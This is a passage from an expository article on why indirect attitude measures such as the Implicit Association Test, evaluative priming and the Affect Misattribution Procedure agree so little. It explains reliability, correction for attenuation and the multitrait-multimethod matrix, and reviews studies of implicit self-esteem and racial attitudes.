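# Low convergence among indirect measures of the same attitude

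## Indirect measures of attitudes and how agreement between them is tested

In psychology, an attitude is a person's evaluation, from favourable to unfavourable, of something such as a political party, an ethnic group, smoking or oneself. Nobody can observe an attitude, so psychologists treat it as a construct, an unobserved property that they try to measure. The simplest way is to ask a question, such as "How warm or cold do you feel toward Democrats?", with answers on a scale from 0 to 10. This is called a direct measure, or self-report. With an indirect measure, researchers do not ask people about the attitude. They have people sort words or judge unfamiliar symbols, and infer the attitude from how performance changes when the task includes the thing being evaluated.

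Since the 1980s psychologists have devised many indirect measures of attitudes. A persistent problem is that measures of the same attitude often rank people differently, so a person near the top of the group on one task may be in the middle on another. Psychologists call agreement between different ways of measuring the same thing convergence, and much of the debate over indirect measures is about why there is so little of it. Researchers studying language models face a related difficulty, because a model's answers to direct questions, word associations, behavior in test scenarios and internal activations can each yield a score for what is supposedly the same attitude. The methods for assessing such disagreement come from the study of mental tests and are older than most of the measures in dispute.

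### Why not simply ask

People do not always want to report their attitudes honestly. Prejudice researchers had long suspected that White Americans who knew the accepted view on race adjusted their survey answers to match it. People may also not know their own attitudes. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998), which introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), used an earlier definition of implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that influence how people feel and act toward things. Under this definition, people can be wrong about their own attitudes. The paper suggested only that the IAT might resist self-presentation, which later work would have to test.

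The word "implicit" has caused confusion ever since, because some psychologists apply it to a procedure that does not ask about the attitude directly, while others apply it to a mental process that is automatic or unconscious. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, prefer the first usage. They point out that memory researchers had shown by the early 1990s that an indirect measure cannot justifiably be treated as a pure indicator of unconscious processes. It is clearer to call the procedure "indirect" and keep "implicit attitude" for the automatic evaluation that, according to some theories, such procedures capture. A person doing an indirect task may guess what it is about and may also be aware of the attitude.

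Distrust of self-reports makes indirect measures hard to validate. Researchers normally check a new measure against an established one, which here is the self-report. But if people shade their answers about race, both good and bad indirect measures of racial attitudes should disagree with those answers. The obvious alternative is to compare indirect measures with each other. Convergence matters because tasks that measure the same underlying attitude should agree about who has more of it.

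### Three tasks

The 1998 paper on the IAT begins with a thought experiment in which faces and names alternate and a person responds to each as fast as possible. The task is easy when the person says "hello" to male faces and male names and "goodbye" to female faces and female names. Most people can tell without trying it that they would slow down if the rule for names were swapped, so that "hello" went with male faces and female names, because they already associate male names with male faces. The IAT replaces the male and female faces with two social groups, and the names with pleasant and unpleasant words. The difference in speed between the two pairings then measures which group the person more easily associates with "pleasant".

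The original paper's first experiment used flowers and insects, about which nearly everyone feels the same way. In one trial, the labels "flower" and "pleasant" appear in one upper corner of the screen and "insect" and "unpleasant" in the other. The word *tulip* appears in the middle. The person presses the key on the flower side, and the computer records the time from the word's appearance to the correct press. If the person presses the wrong key, timing continues until they correct it. The next word comes from the other pair of categories, such as *poison*, which needs the opposite key. In the standard procedure, as described by Greenwald and colleagues in 2021, people first practise sorting flowers from insects and pleasant words from unpleasant ones, for 20 trials each. They then complete 60 combined trials, in a block of 20 and a block of 40. The flowers and insects change sides, and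 people practise for 30 trials before completing another 60 combined trials in which "insect" shares a key with "pleasant". Half the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order.

The score, known as D, uses only the 120 combined trials. The researcher discards responses slower than ten seconds and excludes anyone who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, which is too fast for reading. For the two short blocks, the researcher divides the difference between the average response times by the standard deviation of all the times in both blocks, then does the same for the two long blocks. D is the mean of the two results. For example, a hypothetical person averages 780 milliseconds in the short block where flowers share the key with pleasant words and 940 in the one where insects do, with a standard deviation of 320. The difference of 160, divided by 320,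 is .50. In the long blocks her averages are 700 and 820 with a standard deviation of 300, which gives .40. Her D is therefore .45. The positive sign indicates a preference for flowers over insects, but D does not distinguish liking flowers from disliking insects.

This rule replaced an older one based on raw time differences. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, compared candidate rules on large data sets from online demonstration tests. Their criteria included how well each rule resisted an artefact of response speed and how well its scores correlated with self-reports on the same topic, so self-reports influenced the scoring of a measure that was meant to avoid relying on them.

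Evaluative priming, which Russell Fazio and colleagues published in 1986, is older than the IAT. In each trial, a picture or word, the prime, appears just before a target word, and the person presses a key to say whether the target is good or bad. The idea is that a prime the person likes automatically brings a favourable evaluation to mind, which speeds a "good" response to the target and slows a "bad" one. In *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes*, Fazio, Jackson and colleagues (1995) used photographs of Black and White faces as primes. White participants' scores varied, and the differences predicted some of their other judgements and behaviour related to race, but the scores did not correspond with those on a standard questionnaire about racism.

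*A comparative investigation of seven indirect attitude measures* (Bar-Anan and Nosek, 2013) describes a version with American politicians. People first sort words as good or bad, with no photographs. In later blocks, a politician's photograph precedes each word, and people are told to memorise the photographs for a later test while they continue sorting the words. Suppose, with invented figures again, that someone takes 600 milliseconds to sort a good word after a Democrat and 630 after a Republican, and 640 milliseconds to sort a bad word after a Democrat and 615 after a Republican. This person sorts good words 30 milliseconds faster after a Democrat than after a Republican, and bad words 25 milliseconds slower. The average of the two differences, 27.5 milliseconds, is the measure of the person's preference for Democrats. Unlike the IAT, the task never requires anyone to sort the politicians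 by party. The effect is small compared with the ordinary variation in how long a person takes to press a key.

The Affect Misattribution Procedure (AMP) measures attitudes without using response times. Keith Payne and colleagues introduced it in *An inkblot for attitudes* (2005), a title that refers to the projective tests from which they borrowed part of the logic. A prime flashes up, then a Chinese character, and the participant, who should not be able to read Chinese, judges whether the character is more or less pleasant than average. In *The Pleasantness of Visual Symmetry*, which used dot patterns as primes, the prime appeared for 75 milliseconds, a blank screen for 125 and the character for 100, before visual noise covered it. Participants are told to ignore the prime, but they still tend to call the character pleasant after a pleasant prime. The usual explanation is that they briefly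 like or dislike the prime and mistake that feeling for a reaction to the character.

Scoring the AMP only requires counting "pleasant" answers. In *Hooked on a feeling*, a study of anti-smoking messages, each person saw 24 smoking pictures, 24 pictures without smoking and 24 grey rectangles as a neutral baseline. The score is the share of "pleasant" answers after smoking pictures minus the share after those without smoking. Someone who calls 9 of 24 characters pleasant after smoking pictures and 15 of 24 after the non-smoking ones would score .375 − .625 = −.25, an unfavourable attitude to smoking.

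### Correlation and reliability

These scores come in different units (a ratio, a number of milliseconds, a difference of proportions), so they are not directly comparable. Researchers therefore use the correlation coefficient, r. To calculate it, they express each person's score on each task as a distance above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, then multiply each person's two distances and average the products. The result is 1 if everyone is the same distance from the average in the same direction on both tasks, and −1 if the distances are the same but the directions are opposite. It is 0 if a person's standing on one task carries no information about their standing on the other. For scores that follow a bell curve, a correlation of .25 means that 58 per cent of the people in the upper half on one task are also in the upper half on the other, compared with 50 per cent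 by chance. The figure is 67 per cent for a correlation of .50 and 80 per cent for a correlation of .80.

Correlations do not depend on the average level of the scores. Critics of the IAT have argued that its zero point is misplaced, so that the test overstates how many people prefer White to Black. Moving the zero point would add the same constant to everyone's score, which would leave every correlation unchanged. A test can also produce a large average effect and still rank people poorly. Nearly everybody prefers flowers to insects, so a flower–insect IAT may show a strong preference overall but have little real difference between people to measure.

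Some of the disagreement between two tasks is random error, caused by things like slips of the finger, lapses of attention and outside noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not random error, where variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how widely people's scores differ. One way to estimate reliability is to compare parts of a task completed in a single session. Bar-Anan and Nosek assigned the trials of each task in rotation to three parcels, scored each parcel separately, and computed Cronbach's alpha from the agreement among them. Averaged over three topics, alpha was .88 for the IAT, .69 for the AMP and .57 for evaluative priming. If the parcels vary about equally, an alpha of .57 means that scores from any two parcels correlate at only .31, compared with .71 for the IAT. The priming task had 180 scored trials and the AMP had 48, so a shortage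 of trials does not explain why priming was the least reliable.

Reliability can also be estimated by giving the task twice, and this test–retest reliability is usually lower than internal consistency. The 2021 guidelines for the IAT cite an average internal consistency of .80, from 257 studies, and an average test–retest reliability of .50, from 58. Something that affects a person's score therefore stays the same within a session but changes between sessions. It could be mood, a strategy the person adopted, or which of the two pairings came first. Greenwald and colleagues accept that .50 is too low for a single IAT to diagnose an individual, and compare the IAT to blood pressure, which doctors measure repeatedly for the same reason. The average of eight IATs taken over two years had a reliability of .89. The standard formula for the reliability of an average, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives the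 same value for k = 8 repetitions and a single-test reliability of r = .50 (4 / 4.5 ≈ .89).

Noise pulls correlations toward zero by a calculable amount. Treat each observed score as a true score plus an error, where the true score is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the same task, and assume that the errors have nothing to do with the true scores or with each other. The errors then add nothing to the tendency of the two sets of scores to rise and fall together. They do widen the spread of each set, and a correlation divides by both spreads. Since reliability is the true scores' share of the variance, the standard deviation of the true scores is the square root of the reliability times that of the observed scores. The result is the attenuation formula, which Charles Spearman published in 1904:

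observed r = true r × √(reliability of task X × reliability of task Y)

An IAT with a reliability of .88 and a priming task with a reliability of .57 can be expected to correlate at no more than √(.88 × .57), or about .71, even if their true scores correlate perfectly. Researchers divide an observed correlation by this ceiling to estimate what it would be without measurement error. For these two tasks, an observed correlation of .25 would become about .35.

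The corrected correlation depends heavily on which reliability estimate is used. Bar-Anan and Nosek's average retest correlations were .45 for the IAT and .33 for priming. With these, the ceiling drops to .39 and the same observed correlation of .25 becomes .65, which makes the tasks look like fair substitutes, whereas the other calculation makes them look largely unrelated. The retest figures are rough, with about a hundred people per task and topic, half of them retested within the hour. Retest reliability suits two tasks done on different days. For tasks a few minutes apart, neither estimate is quite right, since a mood may last through both tasks while a strategy for sorting words may not. A corrected correlation should be reported with the reliabilities used, because readers cannot interpret it without them.

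### Method variance

The "true score" in Spearman's formula includes everything the task measures consistently, some of which may have nothing to do with the attitude. Campbell and Fiske (1959) started from this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, and psychologists still use the paper's vocabulary. They treated every test as a combination of a method and a "trait", a term broad enough to include attitudes. Scores vary from person to person partly because people differ in the trait and partly because they react differently to the procedure. The variation due to the procedure is called method variance. It is systematic, so it raises reliability, but a score is invalid to the extent that method variance contributes to it.

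Their oldest example was the halo effect in ratings, which Edward Thorndike had noticed in 1920. Ratings of teachers' intelligence and of the quality of their voices correlated at .63, which is implausibly high for the qualities themselves. Presumably the raters' general impression of a teacher influenced all their ratings. The equivalent in questionnaires is a habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content.

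The IAT's early scoring rule introduced method variance. McFarland and Crouch reported in 2002 that IAT scores in raw milliseconds correlated with how fast people responded in general, and that IATs about racism or self-esteem correlated with control IATs on seemingly unrelated topics. Slow responders tend to have larger time differences whatever the categories are. Cai, Sriram and colleagues rescored the same data with the D measure in *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*. The confound with speed disappeared because D divides each person's time difference by the spread of that person's response times. This removes one source of method variance, but others may remain. The 2021 guidelines warn that the task can also mislead when the items in one category are unfamiliar, because people sort them slowly and the category looks disliked.

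The AMP is not scored from response times, but its scores can also reflect individual differences unrelated to the attitude. According to *Watch the target! Effects in the affective misattribution procedure become weaker*, the prime has less influence, though still some, when people are motivated to judge the character accurately. If participants in an ordinary session differ in this motivation, their scores will differ partly for that reason, and consistently enough to look reliable.

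Campbell and Fiske noted that what counts as method depends on the investigator's purpose. For example, someone who studies political opinions wants to remove the effect of acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, while someone who studies acquiescence wants to measure it.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A correlation between two tests cannot by itself reveal method variance. If an IAT on race and an IAT on self-esteem correlate, the two attitudes may be related, or both scores may reflect skill at taking IATs. To address this, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

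In an invented example, researchers measure two unrelated attitudes, toward smoking and toward a political party, each with an IAT and with evaluative priming. Every score is the sum of .5 times the attitude, .6 times a method component, and random error. The numbers .5 and .6 are called loadings. The method component is the person's general tendency to score high on that kind of task, whatever the topic. The attitudes and method components each have a variance of 1, the error has whatever variance brings the score's total to 1, and all are uncorrelated with one another. Squaring the loadings gives the shares of the score's variance due to the attitude (.25) and the method (.36), which leaves .39 for error. Reliability is the share not due to error, or .61.

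The correlation between any two scores comes from the components they share. Two measures of the smoking attitude share only the attitude, so they correlate at .5 × .5 = .25, while two IATs on different topics share only the method and correlate at .6 × .6 = .36.

| | Smoking, IAT | Party, IAT | Smoking, priming | Party, priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smoking, IAT** | (.61) | | | |
| **Party, IAT** | .36 | (.61) | | |
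| **Smoking, priming** | .25 | 0 | (.61) | |
| **Party, priming** | 0 | .25 | .36 | (.61) |

There are four kinds of cell. The figures in brackets on the diagonal are reliabilities, which Campbell and Fiske also called monotrait-monomethod values, for the same trait measured by the same method. The .25s are validity values (monotrait-heteromethod), for the same trait measured by different methods. The .36s are heterotrait-monomethod values, for different traits measured by the same method. The zeros are heterotrait-heteromethod values, for different traits measured by different methods.

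Convergent validity is evidence that different methods of measuring the same trait correlate. Campbell and Fiske said these correlations should be significantly different from zero and "sufficiently large to encourage further examination", but set no numerical threshold. The correlation of .25 in the invented matrix would probably meet this standard if the sample were large enough.

Their other three criteria concern discriminant validity, which is evidence that measures of different traits do not correlate more than the traits do. First, a validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method. They remarked that this sounds too obvious to need stating, but that the literature often failed it. The invented matrix meets this criterion, since .25 is greater than 0. Second, a validity value should exceed the correlations between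 different traits measured by the same method. The example fails here because scores for different attitudes on the same task correlate at .36, while scores for the same attitude on different tasks correlate at only .25. Lastly, the pattern of correlations among traits should be the same across methods. With only two traits there is no pattern to compare, but with three, if A and B are the most closely related pair under one method, they should also be the most closely related under the others.

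Sampling error makes these comparisons imprecise. With 124 people, the number in Campbell and Fiske's largest data set, a correlation of .25 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about .08 to .41, which is too wide to distinguish .25 from .36 reliably.

Correcting the observed correlation of .25 for unreliability gives .25/√(.61 × .61) = .41. The result is below 1, even though the attitude components of the two tasks correlate perfectly by construction, because the formula removes only random error. The method component repeats from trial to trial, so it counts as reliable. Even with endless trials and no random error, the two measures of attitudes toward smoking would correlate at only .41, while the correlation between the two IATs on unrelated topics would rise from .36 to .59. A modest corrected correlation is therefore compatible with two tasks that measure the same attitude but are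 each influenced more by other things.

The example also assumed that the two methods have nothing in common, which is generous because the IAT and evaluative priming both depend on response times. Suppose their method components correlate at .5. Each correlation between an IAT and a priming score then rises by .6 × .6 × .5, or .18, so the validity values become .43 and the zeros become .18. Correction for noise lifts .43 to .70, and a researcher with only that figure would report good convergence, though the attitude contributes no more to the scores than before. The gap between .43 and .18 is still .25. Campbell and Fiske thought that this kind of relative validity, the common variance specific to a trait over and above shared method variance, was perhaps all that anyone could hope for in practice. Because shared method variance can raise correlations in this way, they wanted the methods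 in a matrix to be as different as possible. They placed reliability and validity on a single continuum, running from agreement between maximally similar ways of measuring a trait (reliability) to agreement between maximally different ones (validity). Agreement between two versions of the IAT is nearer the reliability end.

### What the early matrices showed

In the published data that Campbell and Fiske reviewed, method variance was usually larger than trait variance. One of their earliest cases, from Kelley and Krey in 1934, compared schoolchildren's ratings of one another with scores on a word-association test, for traits such as courtesy and honesty. Ratings of courtesy and ratings of honesty correlated at .74, not far below their reliabilities of .82 and .80. The validity values, which are correlations between the two methods for the same trait, were only .10 to .16 for the four best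 traits. The association test's low reliabilities, from .28 to .42, do not account for this result. Correcting for attenuation raises the value for school drive, the best of the four, only from .16 to .28.

Another of their matrices used data from Burwen and Campbell, who had measured 57 people's attitudes toward their fathers, bosses and peers by interview and by a check-list of descriptive traits. In the interviews, attitudes toward father and boss correlated at .64. This is weak evidence of a general attitude toward authority, because the attitude toward peers, who have no authority, correlated at least as highly with both (.65 with father, .76 with boss). The interview and check-list measures of the same attitude correlated at .40 for father, .23 for peers and −.10 for boss.

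The check-list's reliability for fathers was only .24, so its correlation with even a perfect interview could not be expected to exceed √.24, or .49. The observed .40 is close to that limit, so the disagreement about fathers could be mostly noise. Unreliability cannot explain the result for the boss in the same way, because that correlation was negative and would stay negative after correction. With 57 people, each of these correlations is uncertain by about .25 in either direction, which is a reason not to rely on any one of them. The general pattern across Campbell and Fiske's many matrices is harder to dismiss, and they said they had not gone looking for bad examples.

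Campbell and Fiske expected convergence to fail often, and closed with three possible explanations that an investigator should consider. The first is that neither method is adequate for measuring the trait. The second is that one method works and the other measures something else, which unexpectedly high correlations with other traits in the matrix may help identify. The third is that the trait is not a single thing, and the tendencies people show in one test are specific to that test. This would count against the concept, not the tests, and Campbell and Fiske thought it might lead to better concepts. For attitudes, it would mean that a person has no single evaluation of, say, a social group that shows equally in how they sort words and how they judge Chinese characters.

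An investigator needs more than a single low correlation to choose among these explanations. A third method helps if it agrees with one of the first two and not the other, provided that the agreeing methods don't merely share a procedure. Measuring unrelated traits with the same methods exposes a shared procedure. Full matrices, in which every trait is measured by every method, have remained rare. Trochim, in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, attributes this to the burden of collecting so many measurements and to researchers' wish for a single coefficient, when interpreting the matrix requires judgement. Later statisticians partly met that wish with factor models, which estimate the trait and method loadings from the correlations. Far more often, a study offers what Campbell and Fiske regarded as a fragment, consisting of one trait, two methods, a single correlation between them and perhaps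 a reliability or two. The reader can correct a low correlation of that kind for measurement error, but cannot tell how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the methods and how much from the attitude.

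## Seven measures of implicit self-esteem that did not correlate

Self-esteem is an attitude toward oneself, and people have reasons to overstate it on a questionnaire. In the 1990s psychologists proposed that people also have an "implicit self-esteem", an automatic evaluation of the self that operates outside awareness. Several laboratories built tasks to measure it, and each tended to use its own. In *Stalking the Perfect Measure of Implicit Self-Esteem*, Bosson, Swann and Pennebaker (2000) gave the same people all the tasks they knew of, plus one they had devised. The study used eleven methods, seven indirect and four direct, but measured only one attitude, so it could not fill a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

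The participants were 84 undergraduates at the University of Texas at Austin, one of whom was excluded for not following the instructions. They came to the laboratory twice, about a month apart. Roughly half did the indirect tasks before the questionnaires, and the rest did them after.

### The tasks

Three of the seven were an IAT and two versions of evaluative priming. The self-esteem IAT replaces flowers and insects with words about the person, such as their home town, and words unconnected with them. One priming task showed the word "me" for 200 milliseconds before the target "good" or "bad". The other flashed "me" or "myself" for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to read consciously, before targets such as "winner" and "inferior".

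In two more tasks, people only had to rate how much they liked each letter of the alphabet and each number from 0 to 35, on a scale from 1 to 7. Most people like their own initials and the number of the day they were born more than other people do. The score is how far a person's rating of their own initials or birthday number exceeds the group's average rating.

In the word-completion task, people rated their agreement with statements about themselves and, after each one, completed a word fragment in three different ways. Someone who thinks of "love" early for one fragment and "hate" late for another scores high. Bosson and her co-authors devised the last task, a variant of the Stroop test, in which people pressed a key to identify the colour of sentences such as "I AM GREAT" and "I'M NO GOOD". The researchers expected people with low self-esteem to be slower on the negative sentences, so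 a high score on this task means low self-esteem.

The direct measures were the ten-item Rosenberg scale (the standard questionnaire), separate scales for self-liking and self-competence, and ratings of oneself against other students. Three criterion measures covered outcomes that self-esteem ought to predict. People chose which flattering or unflattering questions a friend should answer about them. They judged whether ambiguous remarks, such as "Is this how you want it?", expressed good or bad feeling toward them. They also wrote about themselves for 20 minutes, and six judges estimated each writer's self-esteem from the essays.

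### The correlations

The four direct measures correlated with one another at .45 to .85. The 21 correlations among the indirect measures ranged from −.14 to .23, with an average of about .02. Only the highest, between the initials and birthday-number tasks, was statistically significant. Twenty-one tests at the 5 per cent level will produce about one significant result even if the measures are unrelated. If this correlation is real, it could come from the method the two tasks share, because both ask for ratings of symbols on the same scale and the scoring does not remove a person's habit of rating everything highly.

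The indirect measures correlated with the direct ones at .07 on average. Psychologists often take such a low correlation as a sign that implicit self-esteem is separate from the self-esteem people report. That inference holds only if the indirect measures correlate better with each other than with the questionnaires, and Bosson and colleagues found that they did not.

Average scores on four of the seven tasks (the IAT, the initials and birthday tasks, and word completion) were clearly above the neutral point, suggesting that students in general like themselves. However, a student's score on one of these tasks was unrelated to their scores on the others. The colour-naming average was also above zero, but a positive score on that task means a negative self-view.

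### What unreliability can explain

Some of the tasks were too noisy to correlate with any other measure. Only four of the 20 trials in the visible priming task used the word "me", so each person's score in a session depended on at most four key presses. The table gives each task's correlation between the two sessions. The researchers averaged the sessions before comparing tasks, so the next column applies the formula for the reliability of an average, with k = 2.

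| Task | Retest correlation | Estimated reliability of the two-session average | Correlations with the other six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | .69 | .82 | −.14 to .04 |
| Initials | .63 | .77 | −.08 to .23 |
| Birthday number | .53 | .69 | −.11 to .23 |
| Word completion | .38 | .55 | −.07 to .12 |
| Subliminal priming | .28 | .44 | −.10 to .08 |
| Visible priming | .08 | .15 | −.14 to .21 |
| Colour naming | −.05 | about 0 | −.10 to .15 |

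Eleven of the 21 correlations involve colour naming or visible priming, and these provide almost no evidence about the construct. Correlations between one of the better tasks and either word completion or subliminal priming are doubtful evidence too. For instance, the reliabilities of subliminal priming and initials (.44 and .77) limit the correlation between them to √(.44 × .77), or .58. With about 80 people, the observed .08 is compatible with a true correlation of up to about .5.

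Given their reliabilities, the IAT and the initials task could correlate at most √(.82 × .77), or .79, but they correlated at −.06. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −.28 to .16, and dividing the upper end by the ceiling of .79 gives .21. This rules out even a moderate correlation obscured by random error. The same calculation for the IAT and birthday numbers, which correlated at −.11, gives an upper limit of about .15. After adjusting for the colour task's reversed scoring, all six of the IAT's correlations with other tasks were in the wrong direction, though none differed reliably from zero.

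The IAT scores may still contain systematic error. The researchers used the 1998 scoring rule, so part of what stayed the same over the month may have been general response speed. This would help explain how the IAT could be fairly reliable and still unrelated to the other measures. That possibility is a good reason to repeat the comparison with better scoring, as others later did.

### When the questionnaires came first

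The order of the tasks affected the correlations between the indirect and direct measures, which averaged .14 among students who filled in the questionnaires first and .00 among those who began with the indirect tasks. The IAT, for example, correlated between .28 and .42 with the four direct measures in the first group and not significantly with any of them in the second. The indirect measures also predicted the criterion measures slightly in the first group (.15 on average) but not in the second (−.03).

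Answering a questionnaire about one's worth may activate the automatic evaluation that the tasks are meant to measure, or it may show people what the tasks are about, so that they respond more deliberately. In his own closing note, Swann found this result among the most troubling, because measures that work only when they "ride on the coattails of explicit measures" might as well be replaced by the questionnaires.

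The effect may not be dependable, though. Anthony Greenwald told the researchers that others who had worked extensively with such measures had not found it. For the initials task, *Indirect (implicit) and direct (explicit) self-esteem measures are virtually unrelated* (Pietschnig, Gittler and colleagues, 2018) combined 105 samples totalling 17,777 people and found an average correlation of .10 with questionnaires. The correlation was somewhat higher when the questionnaires came first, but not significantly so (p = .065). An earlier and much smaller meta-analysis had reported an order effect.

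The direct measures were also much better at predicting the outcomes. They correlated with the judges' impressions of the essays at .32 to .55, compared with .18 to .25 for the IAT and about zero for the other tasks. This comparison favors the direct measures, because the essays are deliberate self-descriptions, much like the questionnaires, and the other two criterion measures are self-reports. A task that measured only what people cannot say about themselves would have had little chance of predicting these outcomes. The IAT did correlate more strongly with the judges' impressions than with the self-reports.

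### Several parts or no such thing

Bosson and colleagues considered three explanations. First, some or all of the tasks might be bad measures. Second, questionnaires may correlate so well because people present themselves in the same flattering way on each. That could explain some of the difference between questionnaires and indirect tasks, but not why correlations among the indirect tasks were near zero. Third, implicit self-esteem might have several unrelated parts, with each task measuring a different one. Mahzarin Banaji, one of the IAT's developers, had recently urged researchers to stop assuming that measures of one construct must correlate. Bosson and colleagues replied that if the tasks measure separate things, they should not all be called measures of "implicit self-esteem".

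Rudolph, Schröder-Abé and colleagues, in *Through a Glass, Less Darkly?*, put the choice more starkly: either implicit self-esteem is heterogeneous or it does not exist. They first tried to rule out poor measurement. In one study, 102 students did an IAT, now scored with the D score, and the initials task on two occasions. The tasks correlated at .06 the first time and −.07 the second. In another study, 60 students did the IAT and a single-category version that drops the "not me" words, so that dislike of others cannot raise the score. The two versions had reliabilities of .80 and .88 but correlated at .09, although with so few people the true correlation could be above .3.

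Their third study made the tasks as comparable as possible. It paired the IAT with the go/no-go task, which measures how accurately people press the space bar when a word belongs to either of two named categories and hold back when it does not. The 195 students saw the same words and categories in both tasks. The correlation was .15 with the old IAT scoring, .18 with the new one and .27 after a statistical model removed random error. The tasks therefore converged somewhat when they had the same content and random error was removed, but the scores still shared only about 7 per cent of their variance. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement came from the procedures, since the IAT holds accuracy steady and measures speed while the go/no-go task does the reverse.

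In a larger study, *Are Implicit Self-Esteem Measures Valid for Assessing Individual and Cultural Differences?* (2015), Falk, Heine and colleagues found even weaker correlations. They tested 107 European Canadians, 187 Asian Canadians and 112 Japanese students on eight indirect tasks, including the AMP and three kinds of IAT. The average correlation among the indirect scores was .005, .002 and −.02 in the three groups, compared with .49, .50 and .41 among the questionnaires. No two indirect scores correlated above .29 in any group. Friends' ratings and the other outcomes correlated on average at .04 or less with the indirect measures and at .20 to .29 with the questionnaires.

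One odd result in these data is a clear case of method variance. The go/no-go task gives one accuracy score when the targets are "self" and "pleasant" and another when they are "self" and "unpleasant". People with high self-esteem should do well on the first and badly on the second, but the two scores correlated positively, at about .8 in every group, presumably because people who are good at the task are good at both halves. This pair lowers the overall average correlation by only a few hundredths.

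Falk and colleagues then tested whether implicit self-esteem has parts, in which case aiming the tasks at one part should strengthen the correlations. They recruited 582 Americans online and divided them into three groups. One group did the tasks as usual, and another first wrote for five minutes about how they felt about themselves at work or school. For the third, the IATs used words for competence and incompetence instead of pleasant and unpleasant words. The indirect measures correlated at .10 on average in the ordinary condition and at .04 in each of the others, where they also predicted the outcomes no better. The two IATs correlated with each other at about .3 in all three groups, but neither correlated above .01 with liking for one's initials.

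This counts against one version of the several-parts reading, but the test was limited. Nobody can adapt the initials task to measure competence specifically, so in the third group it remained a general measure alongside two specific ones. Most of the outcomes, such as mood and pride, were also general. A fair test would need at least two quite different indirect tasks for each part, and outcomes specific to that part. The weakness of the several-parts reading is that any correlation near zero is consistent with it until its supporters name the parts.

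Falk and colleagues speculated that people may not form automatic associations with themselves, since their attention is usually on other things. But that makes it hard to explain why people on average sort "me" with pleasant words much faster than with unpleasant ones. *Implicit Self-Esteem*, a 2011 review by Buhrmester, Blanton and Swann, found no strong or consistent support for either the IAT or the name-letter task as a measure of self-esteem. It proposed that the IAT measures a generalized automatic affect and the name-letter task an "implicit egotism", a fondness for things connected with oneself. If so, both tasks can show positive averages and still be unrelated to each other. This account leaves open whether people have evaluations of themselves that they cannot or will not report, though the review maintained that they surely do.

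Later work on name letters fits this account. In *State-Trait Decomposition of Name Letter Test Scores*, Perinelli, Alessandri and colleagues (2018) followed scores over time and found them highly stable, but unrelated to either the lasting or the passing component of reported self-esteem. Fluctuating self-regard, which some researchers had blamed for the low retest correlations, is therefore a poor explanation here. The task measures something consistently, but the study compared it with questionnaires, so someone who believes that implicit and reported self-esteem are independent can accept the result.

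### Defences and replacements

Some evidence points the other way. Gebauer and colleagues (2008) asked people a single question, how much they liked their name, and reported that the answers correlated positively with the name-letter task, the self-esteem IAT and questionnaires. The correlation with the IAT is the most informative, because liking a name is close to liking its letters and the question is nearly a self-report. Bluemke and Friese (2012) found that an IAT using a person's own first name and birthday correlated better with self-ratings and observers' ratings than one using "me" and "you". Including such details is probably a good idea when building this kind of test. But their absence can't explain the earlier results, because the Texas study and the first study by Falk and colleagues had already used them.

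In 2020 Greenwald, Banaji and other supporters of the IAT described the evidence for its self-esteem version as limited, and pointed to tests of "balance" as some of the best support. These tests assume that people who associate themselves with a group and with good things should also associate the group with good things. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, replied that this is a weak test of whether the IAT ranks people by self-esteem, and that its failure to correlate with other indirect measures and with informants' ratings is strong evidence that it does not. His argument is stronger on the narrow question of ranking people. The failure to correlate has recurred with improved scoring, newer tasks and participants in several countries.

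Automatic self-evaluation may exist even if these tasks fail to measure it. Some researchers have tried a different kind of task. Jusepeitis (2023), in *Implicit self-esteem?*, concluded that tasks built on associations between words may not capture automatic self-evaluation, and got more promising results with tasks that measure whether people spontaneously treat statements about themselves as true. Dentale (2020) also reported significant correlations between a statement-based task and self-report questionnaires. Such tasks resemble questionnaires more than the IAT does, which may itself raise the correlation. A better test would be whether they also correlate with an indirect measure that contains no statements.

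## Why the IAT and evaluative priming disagreed about racial attitudes

Racial attitudes offered an easier case than self-esteem, which may be unusually hard to measure, and the Texas study's seven tasks, which had little in common. By the late 1990s, the two leading indirect measures of racial attitudes were the IAT and evaluative priming, both based on response times. Yet the two correlated at only .05 in data that Fazio collected in 1999, and Sherman and colleagues found an average correlation of .06 for attitudes toward smoking. In *Relations Between Implicit Measures of Prejudice*, Olson and Fazio (2003) reported correlations between −.13 and .05 from four studies in their own laboratory, with more than 300 participants in total.

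The scores may have been too noisy to correlate strongly. Or the two tasks may lead people to process the faces or names differently, so someone could score high on one and low on the other without any error in either score.

### Four sessions with the same students

Cunningham, Preacher and Banaji (2001) tested the first explanation in *Implicit Attitude Measures* by giving people the same tasks repeatedly. They analysed data from 93 students at Ohio State University, who attended four sessions two weeks apart. At each session the students did an ordinary race IAT, an IAT with a response deadline, and an evaluative priming task with a response deadline. They also filled in the Modern Racism Scale, a questionnaire about race in American society. The three indirect tasks used the same twelve faces and the same words.

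In the priming task, a face appeared for 200 milliseconds and a blank screen for 100, followed by a good or bad word. Students had to sort the word between 200 and 600 milliseconds after it appeared. People make many mistakes at that speed, so the score was a difference in accuracy. Students sorted 76 per cent of words correctly when a White face preceded a good word or a Black face a bad one, and 71 per cent with the opposite pairings. On the ordinary IAT, they took 613 milliseconds on average when White shared a key with good, and 744 when White shared a key with bad.

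These are strong average effects, but the tasks did not rank the students consistently. The correlations that Cunningham and colleagues published yield these averages:

| Scores compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| IAT with IAT, different sessions | .32 |
| Priming with priming, different sessions | .25 |
| IAT with priming, same session | .22 |
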